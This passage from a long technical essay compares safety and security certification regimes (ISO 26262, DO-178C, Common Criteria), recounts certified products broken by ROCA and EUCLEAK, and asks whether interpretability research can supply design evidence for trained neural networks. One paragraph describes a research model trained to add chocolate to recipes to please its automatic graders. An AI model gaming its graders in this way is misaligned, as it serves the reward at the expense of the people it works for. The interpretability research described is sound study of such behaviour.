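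ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries (1 to 3), how often drivers are in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (1 to 4), and how hard it would be to keep control (1 to 3). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), with the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

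Steering that locks at motorway speed would score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, a total of 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. If at least 90% of drivers could still avoid an accident, the controllability score would fall to 2 and the hazard to ASIL C. The grade therefore depends partly on an estimate of how well drivers would cope. ISO 26262 sets failure-rate targets only for random hardware faults, not for software mistakes.

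### Why testing cannot confirm the strictest targets

Suppose a program fails at an average rate of *λ* per hour in normal use. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is exp(−*λT*). A tester who has seen no failures can reject a rate of *λ* with 99% confidence if a program that bad would have failed by then in at least 99% of cases. This requires

exp(−*λT*) ≤ 0.01, so *T* ≥ ln(100)/*λ* ≈ 4.6/*λ*.

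For 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, *T* is about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would take 525 years. If the program failed, repairing it might introduce a new mistake, so much of the earlier evidence would no longer apply. Even demonstrating the upper limit of SIL 1 for continuous use, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, would take one computer 53 years.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible shortcuts for quantifying software reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The first was to extrapolate from the improvement that follows each repair. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, but on only 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would appear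 so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, this is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

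The evidence suggests that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Developers also can't easily test whether their own versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, but a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

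*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief that evidence can change. In the paper's model, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours. To conclude from a thousand hours without failure that the program has an even chance of running for a million, an observer more or less has to believe this before the test begins.

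Testing works better for systems that rarely have to act than for those that act many times a second, such as flight control programs. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system may face a real emergency once in many years, but a laboratory can simulate thousands of them. About 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, if they are representative of real ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume a lower probability for software. Plant designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection.

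### Whether a rigorous process justifies a failure rate

If testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, other evidence is needed. Under DO-178C, developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, the standard's drafters found that the available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Many people still read the software level as evidence of a failure rate. Rapita Systems, for example, lists a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ beside level A.

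IEC 61508 connects the two more closely, because each SIL stands for both a band of failure rates and a set of techniques. At SIL 4, the standard highly recommends statistical testing of the software, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence a process's past successes justify. If all *n* earlier products of a process met their reliability targets, an observer who began with no opinion about the process should believe that the next product will meet its target with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the observer should still expect a one in twelve chance that the next product will miss its target. Even this is optimistic, since the next product may differ from earlier ones, and nobody could have measured whether those met a target of 10⁻⁹. They consider it unreasonable to exempt software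 from numerical requirements when engineers apply them to the rest of the system. In their view, aviation certifiers require a very low failure probability, cannot prove it, and so fall back on "some other, insufficient method".

Regulators can reply that they never claimed to measure software reliability. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as worn parts, and considers airliners' safety record acceptable. This is a reasonable defence of using DO-178C, since careful reviews and tests do find mistakes. But the safety analysis is still incomplete, because engineers who show that hardware faults will open the thrust reversers less than once in a billion hours do not know how often software will.

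Later Bayesian work, to which Littlewood and Strigini both contributed, offers a better reply. Since software does not wear out, a program with no dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. A rigorous process can therefore count as evidence that the program has no such faults, which is a different claim from a low failure rate. If the probability of this is *p*, the probability of running for *T* hours without a dangerous failure is

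*p* + (1 − *p*) × (average of exp(−*λT*) over the rates *λ* that a faulty program might have).

This is at least *p*, no matter how large *T* is. A calculation in the two researchers' earlier paper shows why this helps. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Someone who is 90% sure the software has no dangerous faults can already be at least 90% sure the fleet will have none of these failures. Experts can debate whether 90% is justified, but they have little basis for judging whether the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

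A 10% chance of a fault could still be alarming if the fault might cause a crash every month. Failure-free operation makes this less likely. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability of one in the next *T* hours is

(1 − *p*)*x*(1 − *x*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*), where *x* = exp(−*λT*).

With *p* = 0.9, this risk never exceeds about 2.6% for any value of *λ*, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one already, and one that causes rare failures probably won't cause one soon. An observer with no opinion about the program would put the risk at 50%, so process evidence can make a large difference when combined with experience.

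The same idea partly justifies relying on redundancy. Suppose a complex shutdown system fails in one emergency in 10,000, and a much simpler backup has a 1% chance of containing any fault. Engineers can't multiply the two systems' failure rates, because both may fail in the same difficult emergencies. But whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which emergency occurs, so the probability that both systems fail is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. This assumes that doubts about the two estimates are unrelated, which may be false if both systems rely on the same description of what counts as an emergency.

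The argument now depends on the evidence for *p*. Under the formula for a good record, eight fault-free products in a row would justify a *p* of 90%. A company could plausibly build eight similar products, but it would have to know that none contained a dangerous fault, and years of trouble-free service are only indirect evidence of that. Proof is more direct evidence. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The proof of the seL4 kernel has arguably changed that, within its assumptions about hardware and timing.

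A value of *p* also has to allow for mistakes in the requirements. The Warsaw A320's software could have matched its specification perfectly and still delayed reverse thrust. Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 assigns a value of *p* to any level, so an assessor who wants one has to estimate it from the record of similar products.

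## Whether higher levels have meant better products

An assessor needs the record of similar products to estimate how likely a certified product is to contain a dangerous flaw. That record is patchy, but it includes some well-documented failures with different causes. The level may have been too low, so evaluators never looked at the part with the flaw. The developer's claim may have been too narrow to cover the flaw. Or the evaluators may have had the relevant evidence but not understood it. A higher level helps only with the first of these causes.

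### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars to get an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000, which it received in October 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* states that the certificate covered three editions of the system, each with Service Pack 3 and a specific hotfix.

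Microsoft had based its claims on an American protection profile for operating systems. The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes this profile as protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes another restriction, that the profile suits networked computers "only if the entire network operates under the same constraints" and has a single management. An office computer connected to the internet doesn't meet that condition. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in a network service of Windows 2000 and XP, and its author was the type of attacker that the profile didn't cover.

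Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, had already made this objection in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. According to lewko's *Justifying the Common Criteria Security Evaluation*, a summary on the website Slashdot, he concluded that buyers could be reasonably confident that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

Shapiro also thought that buyers should ask for higher levels. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) accused the Common Criteria community of "grade inflation". He thought its members exaggerated what the levels achieved and understated the importance of the higher ones because they feared that buyers would think assurance impossibly difficult. But a higher level would not have answered his main objection, because an EAL6 evaluation against the same profile would only have given stronger grounds for believing that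 Windows kept out casual intruders.

### What evaluations cost and what they fix

GAO found that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. They also paid the laboratory a fee that varied with the level, the laboratory and the product. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that those available were not the current versions. Little seems to have changed since. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator at an American laboratory, reports that evaluations still take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

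Officials of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found errors in the documents of all 90 products it had evaluated. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they develop software.

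This is good evidence that evaluators get some flaws repaired before a product is certified, although it comes from people with a stake in the programme. The number of fixes is also hard to interpret. A vendor could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it, and two or three fixes may be a small share of the flaws in a large product.

GAO could not establish whether the programme was effective. NIAP had not collected figures on flaws and fixes, which officials blamed on non-disclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. Without figures for each level, nobody could tell whether an EAL4 evaluation found more flaws than an EAL2 one. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary statistics, and the Department of Defense agreed.

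### Thousands of certificates against known flaws

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who run the sec-certs database, studied the question using public records. For *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), they collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software compared each product's name, vendor and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

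Researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certified products, or about 7%. Of the 3,114 vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product was certified. The most common types, such as buffer overflows, were similar to those in open-source software.

The researchers then calculated rank correlations between assurance requirements and the vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. A correlation of −1 would mean that stricter requirements always go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean there is no such tendency.

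| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

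Products at higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as those at lower levels, but less severe ones. The similar counts are weak evidence against the levels, because only 684 certificates (13%) matched any product in the vulnerability database. A count of zero often means only that the database does not list the product.

The second result is more encouraging. It fits the idea that deeper evaluation removes the worst flaws, but it has other possible explanations. Severity can be calculated only for products with a vulnerability, at most 362 of them, and the correlations don't adjust for the type of product. A one-way link at EAL7 may have milder flaws than a web server at EAL2 because the link does less. The strongest correlation is with configuration management, which is how a developer keeps track of versions and components. Perhaps careful companies both do this well and write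 better software.

The analysis also provides little evidence about whether evaluators need to understand a design. Of the six families of design evidence, it includes only the functional specification, which describes the product from outside and has the weakest correlation with severity in the table. Because smart card makers seldom report flaws to the database, Janovsky and colleagues also had to leave out smart cards, which have most of the certificates at the highest levels.

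### ROCA: keys that were too regular

An RSA key pair is based on two large secret primes. Their product is public, and anyone who can factor it can calculate the private key. Infineon, a German chip maker, sped up key generation by having its library construct primes of the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of many small primes. The chip chose only *k* and *a* at random. No number of this form is divisible by any of the small primes in *M*, so the chip found a prime sooner. But far fewer primes have this form than there are primes of the same length.

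An attacker needs only the public key, and for a 2048-bit key can narrow the search to about 2³⁴ possible values of *a*. A known mathematical method tests each value in a fraction of a second on one processor core. In a talk about the flaw, Ansper (2017) gave the total as about 140 years of computing per key, but an attacker can divide the work among rented machines. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the laboratory that led the discovery, put the maximum cost at about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key and $76 for a 1024-bit key. When the researchers announced the flaw, known as ROCA, in October 2017, they had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys.

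The affected chips had been certified at EAL5+, and certificates for them list the RSA library as part of the evaluated product. At that level the laboratory had access to the source code. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the flaw, because the keys worked and the random number generator was sound. The CRoCS researchers noticed the pattern in a large collection of keys, without looking at the code.

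The laboratory's report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators overlooked the formula or considered it safe. The Common Criteria may have contributed, since they don't cover the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms and leave its assessment to national schemes. Evaluators could therefore confirm that the code matched its description without anyone having to check whether the described method produced enough different primes.

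Evaluating a chip's design cannot rule out defects in individual chips, and such defects can produce weak keys. In 2013 Bernstein et al. factored 184 keys from Taiwanese citizens' smart cards. The chip had an EAL4+ certificate, according to *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, but CRoCS attributes the weak keys to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards.

### EUCLEAK: a mask that was too small

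Infineon's chips also create signatures with a method called ECDSA. To sign a message, a chip picks a new secret number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*,

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, and *r* and *s* form the signature. *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

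The chip calculated *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm, whose steps take more or less time depending on the numbers. An attacker with a probe near the chip can measure these times from its electromagnetic signal. Infineon had anticipated this sort of attack and made the chip first multiply *k* by a random mask, but the mask was small enough to find by trying possible values.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) used this flaw to extract a key from a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in to online accounts. The attack needs a few minutes with the opened device, equipment costing about €10,000 and a day of computing. According to Roche, the flaw had existed for 14 years and gone unnoticed in about 80 evaluations, all at AVA_VAN.4 or 5, the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis.

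The laboratories had the source code, so they could see the algorithm and the mask. Other experts had misjudged the algorithm too. Roche quotes a 2020 paper in which researchers considered it safe, to the best of their knowledge, because nobody had published an attack on it. Evaluators who checked the code against known attacks would probably have reached the same conclusion.

German certifiers did not accept the flaw in Infineon's chips once it was public, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products met the criteria again only with updated software. Infineon could still argue that its chips performed as certified. Roche's project spread over two years, with long pauses, and under the general scoring table an expert who needs more than six months scores 25 points for time and expertise alone, which is more than even an EAL7 product must withstand. But smart card laboratories use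 a different table. Kondziela's (2025) *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* describes how the security company NCC Group later set out to reproduce the attack for a client.

### Who pays, and who draws the boundary

Developers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which Janovsky and colleagues call a conflict of interest that encourages laboratories to pass products that should fail. The same laboratory usually does later re-evaluations, because others lack the confidential details. Accreditation and the certification body's reviewers provide a check, but reviewers are scarce. NIAP lost about ten in fiscal year 2005 and needed one to two years to train each replacement.

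A developer can also get an easier evaluation, without any favour from the laboratory, by excluding the exposed parts of the product. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose evaluation rested on the assumption that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. Another way is to assign security functions to the product's surroundings, for example by assuming that a company directory checks passwords. Patel notes that each such assumption may be reasonable, but that enough of them leave little for the evaluation to test. Certifiers sometimes object. Patel cites a public security target in which the developer recorded expanding the evaluation's boundary in response to the certifiers' comments.

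Documents written for the evaluation are another weak point. Patel describes vendors assembling functional specifications from datasheets and copying security targets from earlier products, including claims that are no longer true. An evaluator might read a list of twelve encryption options and find that the device offers nine. Such documents don't show what the product does or whether its engineers understand it.

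Smart card makers have a further incentive to keep their designs secret, because an attack scores more points if it requires confidential knowledge. *Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (Svenda, 2025) lists certification ratings among the reasons makers keep as much as possible proprietary. Secrecy slows attackers down, but it also keeps away independent researchers, such as Svenda and the others who discovered ROCA, who might otherwise find a flaw before millions of chips are in use.

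No one knows how often these incentives change a verdict. Janovsky and colleagues call their evidence on trimmed boundaries anecdotal. Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claim about how common each problem is.

### Why the United States dropped the levels

From about 2009 NIAP moved away from evaluations in which a vendor chose its own claims and level. American officials wanted results that they could compare between products and that did not depend on the laboratory. Two firewalls at EAL4 could have different claims, and their evaluators could have examined different samples of code and tried different attacks. Evaluations also took so long that agencies often had to choose between a certified product and a current one.

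NIAP now requires "exact conformance" to a protection profile for the type of product, so the vendor may not add requirements or leave any out. The profile comes with prescribed tests. In one, evaluators present a device with a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates and check that it refuses the connection. These rules remove much of the vendor's freedom to choose which parts of the product are evaluated, and a second laboratory can repeat the tests.

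The drawback is that evaluators examine the design in less depth. These profiles typically require design evidence similar to that of EAL1, with no source code, which is probably why the certificate for Juniper's switches is at that level. Prescribed tests can reveal that a device accepts a broken certificate chain, but are unlikely to reveal a flaw that the profile's writers did not anticipate. Profiles can still require detailed evidence on a single point. For example, vendors of products that generate keys must explain where the randomness physically comes from and supply raw data from the source. According to Patel, many cannot, because the source is in another company's chip and that company will not document it.

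In 2014 the members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement made a similar change. They had accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since then they have accepted certificates based on profiles they develop together, and have recognised other evaluations only up to EAL2. An EAL5 certificate therefore counts as EAL2 in many member countries. The members wanted comparable and repeatable results at a reasonable cost, which are hard to achieve when evaluators select code and judge a design for themselves. A group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves, mainly for smart cards and similar devices.

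### Cards and aircraft

Smart cards are the best case for deep evaluation. They have few functions, and European laboratories share attack methods and try them on real chips. As *CHES 2016 tutorial part 1* explains, card makers typically buy a chip, add an operating system and have the combination certified, so evaluators examine the product in stages. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the database across all certified smart cards. Under-reporting explains some of this, but the published attacks also suggest that the chips are hard to break. An earlier attack by Roche and a colleague on Google's Titan security key required about ten hours with the device. Roche still recommends a vulnerable YubiKey over a login method without a secure chip.

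Evaluation in stages creates a risk that the second developer will misunderstand the first one's product. In 2019 researchers recovered keys from the Athena IDProtect, a certified card, by timing its signatures. The card used a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions, "secure" and "fast", and the library's public security target stated that the fast ones had no protection against such measurements. The card's developers probably used the fast ones by mistake. Its evaluators either did not check which functions the card called or did not see why it mattered.

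Aviation software has a strong record. Despite decades of flights under computer control, investigators do not appear to have traced any fatal airliner crash to code that departed from its requirements. It is hard to say how much the software levels contributed to this record, since aircraft also have redundant systems and trained pilots, and no one has compared similar programs developed at different levels.

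The known accidents mostly involve wrong requirements. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that worked as Boeing had specified repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within seconds, so it classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as only a major failure, and its engineers analysed the function less thoroughly than they would have for a catastrophic one. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly lost height and several passengers were injured. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data and had airlines modify about 6,000 aircraft, most of them by reinstalling an earlier version of the software.

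### Would a higher level have helped?

A higher assurance level would not have helped with Windows 2000 or the network camera, because their security claims were too narrow. A buyer can often detect this problem by reading the assumptions in the security target, without any technical evidence about the design.

For ROCA and EUCLEAK, a higher level would probably have made little difference. The evaluators already had the source code, and the proofs required at EAL6 and EAL7 mostly concern rules such as who may read which memory. They would not normally cover the number of possible primes or the time a calculation takes. The evaluations needed a mathematician to ask how many keys the formula could produce, or a specialist to doubt that the mask was large enough. The standard gives such people access to the evidence, but it cannot guarantee that a laboratory will have them or that they will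 think of the right question.

The clearest example of a level that was too low is the 737 MAX, where a wrong judgement about severity led to a shallower analysis. There may be many similar cases among Common Criteria products, but they are hard to identify. To show that EAL2 was too low for a product that failed, evaluators who did not know about the flaw would have to find it when evaluating the same version at EAL4. Laboratories do not seem to have published such experiments. Famous failures are also a biased sample, since researchers get more attention for breaking an EAL5+ chip than an EAL2 printer.

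## What counts as a design description of a trained neural network

The evaluators who missed the flaws in Infineon's chips could at least read code that engineers had written for a purpose. Engineers also write the program that runs a trained neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that nobody chose individually. A small network has thousands of weights, and the largest language models have trillions.

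Developers choose the architecture, which fixes how many neurons there are and how they connect. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number, often replacing negative totals with zero. Developers also choose the training data and the objective, a formula for how wrong the network's output is. The weights start as random numbers. Training software runs the network on examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts every weight a little:

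new weight = old weight − *η* × (change in error per unit change in the weight),

where *η* is a small step size. It repeats this many thousands of times. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare the process to evolution, because the rule is simple but the mechanisms it produces are intricate.

### The design evidence, item by item

| Evidence | In a conventional product | In a trained network |
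|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | What each command does | Input and output formats, labelled examples, documents about desired behaviour |
| Subsystems and modules | Parts that engineers gave a purpose | Layers and neurons that nobody gave a purpose |
| Implementation representation | Source code | Weights, with the code that runs them |
| Correspondence | A mapping from the design to the code | Partial explanations that researchers work out after training |
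| Formal model | Security rules with a proof | Proofs of narrow numerical properties, mostly for small networks |

A functional specification has to describe the actions behind every interface. For a signature card, that might take a page per command. A chatbot has essentially one interface, which accepts any text, and nobody can list what it will do with each input. The description "it predicts the next word" is true but says little about what the chatbot will do, just as "parameter i is an integer" says little about what the parameter is for.

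Developers publish documents about how their chatbots should behave, and evaluators can test the chatbots against them. But these documents describe the behaviour that training aims for. Nobody derived the network from them step by step, so evaluators cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that implements it. For an image classifier, the closest thing to a specification is often the set of labelled training pictures, which defines the task only by example.

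A neural network's architecture specifies its parts but not their purposes. An engineer can give the exact formula for layer 12 of a language model, but layer 11 usually has the same formula with different weights. The formula therefore does not explain what layer 12 contributes, which a subsystem description should do. If a chatbot must refuse to help poisoners, nobody knows in advance which neurons produce the refusal, so the developer has no basis for labelling any neuron non-interfering.

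### Do weights count as an implementation representation?

The 2022 Common Criteria require an implementation representation to allow the developer to create the product "without further design refinement". Weights meet this requirement if the developer also supplies the architecture, the program that runs the network and details such as the precision of the arithmetic. Anyone with all of these can run the network without making another design decision.

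The standard also requires the representation to be in the form that the development staff use, and it is less clear whether the weights meet this requirement. Engineers usually change a network's behaviour by changing the data or the objective and training it further, and they rarely edit weights by hand. Arguably, then, the training code and data are the source code and the weights are like a compiled program.

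Whether the weights or the training code and data meet the definition depends on whether training makes design decisions. If it does, only the weights meet it, because the training code and data leave those decisions open. If training is just a build step, like compiling, the training code and data meet it, but an evaluator who reads them still won't learn how the finished network works. The Common Criteria require developers who use several forms of the representation to supply all of them, so an evaluator could reasonably ask for the weights as well as the training code and data.

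An evaluator given a neural network's weights has the same difficulty as with obfuscated code, but cannot demand the readable original because no person wrote one. The stated purpose of this family of requirements is to give the evaluator something "in a form that can be analysed". Weights satisfy the definition, but they serve this purpose only if evaluators can analyse them.

Someone with a trained network's weights can record what every neuron does on any input, switch neurons off, and calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most. Interpretability researchers use this access to reconstruct how networks work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement comparing their goal to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code".

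### Tracing how a model reached an answer

One obstacle is that a neuron in a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this by training a second network to imitate the layers of neurons in the first. The units of this replacement network, called features, are mostly inactive, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. For a given prompt, software then draws a graph of which features influenced other features and the output.

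Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph resembles a description of subsystems and their interactions, but it covers only one answer to one prompt.

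The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement network is also inexact. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report an error of 21.7% in reproducing the output of the original layers, even with 30 million features. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement produced the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident.

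The graphs also leave out how the model decides which earlier words to use. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with three options. The graph indicated that the model answered "B" because a feature marked that option as correct. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, which an evaluator would want to know.

### Networks trained to be readable

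EAL5's requirement for well-structured internals has a rough counterpart in neural network research. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

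For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task alone. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and a later part of the network copied this information to the end of the string.

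The circuit for closing nested lists has a flaw. The model needs to track how many brackets are open, but its circuit divides the number of opening brackets by the length of the text and treats the list as nested if the result is large enough. If the threshold were 0.1, two open brackets among 15 tokens would give 0.13, and the model would correctly close both. Among 30 tokens, they would give 0.07, and the model would close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Aircraft software developers would have to document a choice like this average as a derived requirement, but here the average came from training and nobody chose it.

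This is the best evidence that a network can have something like a module description, and that the description helps find flaws. But the researchers picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and could not easily go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of single weights can be explained in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

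### Are single neurons understandable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on ordinary neurons too early. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and reported that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of an older model's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

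Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and presents the 90% as a rough estimate within a working hypothesis. That estimate depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron learned to respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". Cammarata considers this a single job with offshoots, but an evaluator might count more than one.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found support for a related claim at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospels. Its effect on the output explains this seemingly arbitrary pairing, since it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed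 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that individual facts are spread over many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

A module description should also predict what the module does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then gave them to another model. Using a neuron's description, that model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity word by word. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This is impressive for a short description in English, but the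 Common Criteria call for a module description from which a programmer could rebuild the module.

The number of neurons is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's specialised parts with only a 2.9% increase in prediction error. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

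Even if each of those neurons has an accurate label, an evaluator has hundreds of thousands of module descriptions for a single token and no overview. The Common Criteria call this situation incomprehensible when it arises in complex conventional products. The autumn results therefore help most at the lowest level of the design description. They suggest that the parts have meanings, but do not yet explain how the parts together produce a refusal or a lie. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a separate test of the 90% estimate would be useful, and inneratom-ai has announced one.

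### Checking an explanation by intervention

Researchers test a proposed explanation by changing the network and seeing whether the effects match. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features became weaker, while those for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that "Austin" follows "Dallas".

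Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was sufficient by freezing every neuron outside it at its average activity and checking that the model could still do the task. They tested whether it was necessary by freezing only the neurons in the circuit, and found that performance collapsed. The usual standard for sufficiency was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

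These interventions are real tests, since the predictions could have failed. But the Common Criteria's correspondence evidence has to show that a description is accurate and complete, and interventions establish much less. A correspondence proof for the one-way link covered every command in every state. An equivalent proof for a network would have to show that the explanation predicts the output for every input, and that nothing outside the explanation can change that output.

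An intervention can also succeed when the explanation it tests accounts for only a small part of the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to favour certain quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because they supposedly pleased its automatic graders. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When Lindsey's team suppressed the features that represent the graders' supposed tastes, the answer changed to vegetables. But according to the graph, most of the influence came from other pathways that linked cooking in general to chocolate, so the change doesn't show that the model answered "Chocolate" mainly to please the graders. The team suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which can have more effect than removing them.

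Small mismatches also grow as they pass through the network. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the replacement they use for a given prompt, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Across pairs of features, the influence their graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching one feature off. This is good enough to suggest where to look, but a certifier would be unlikely to accept a design document that matched the code only that closely.

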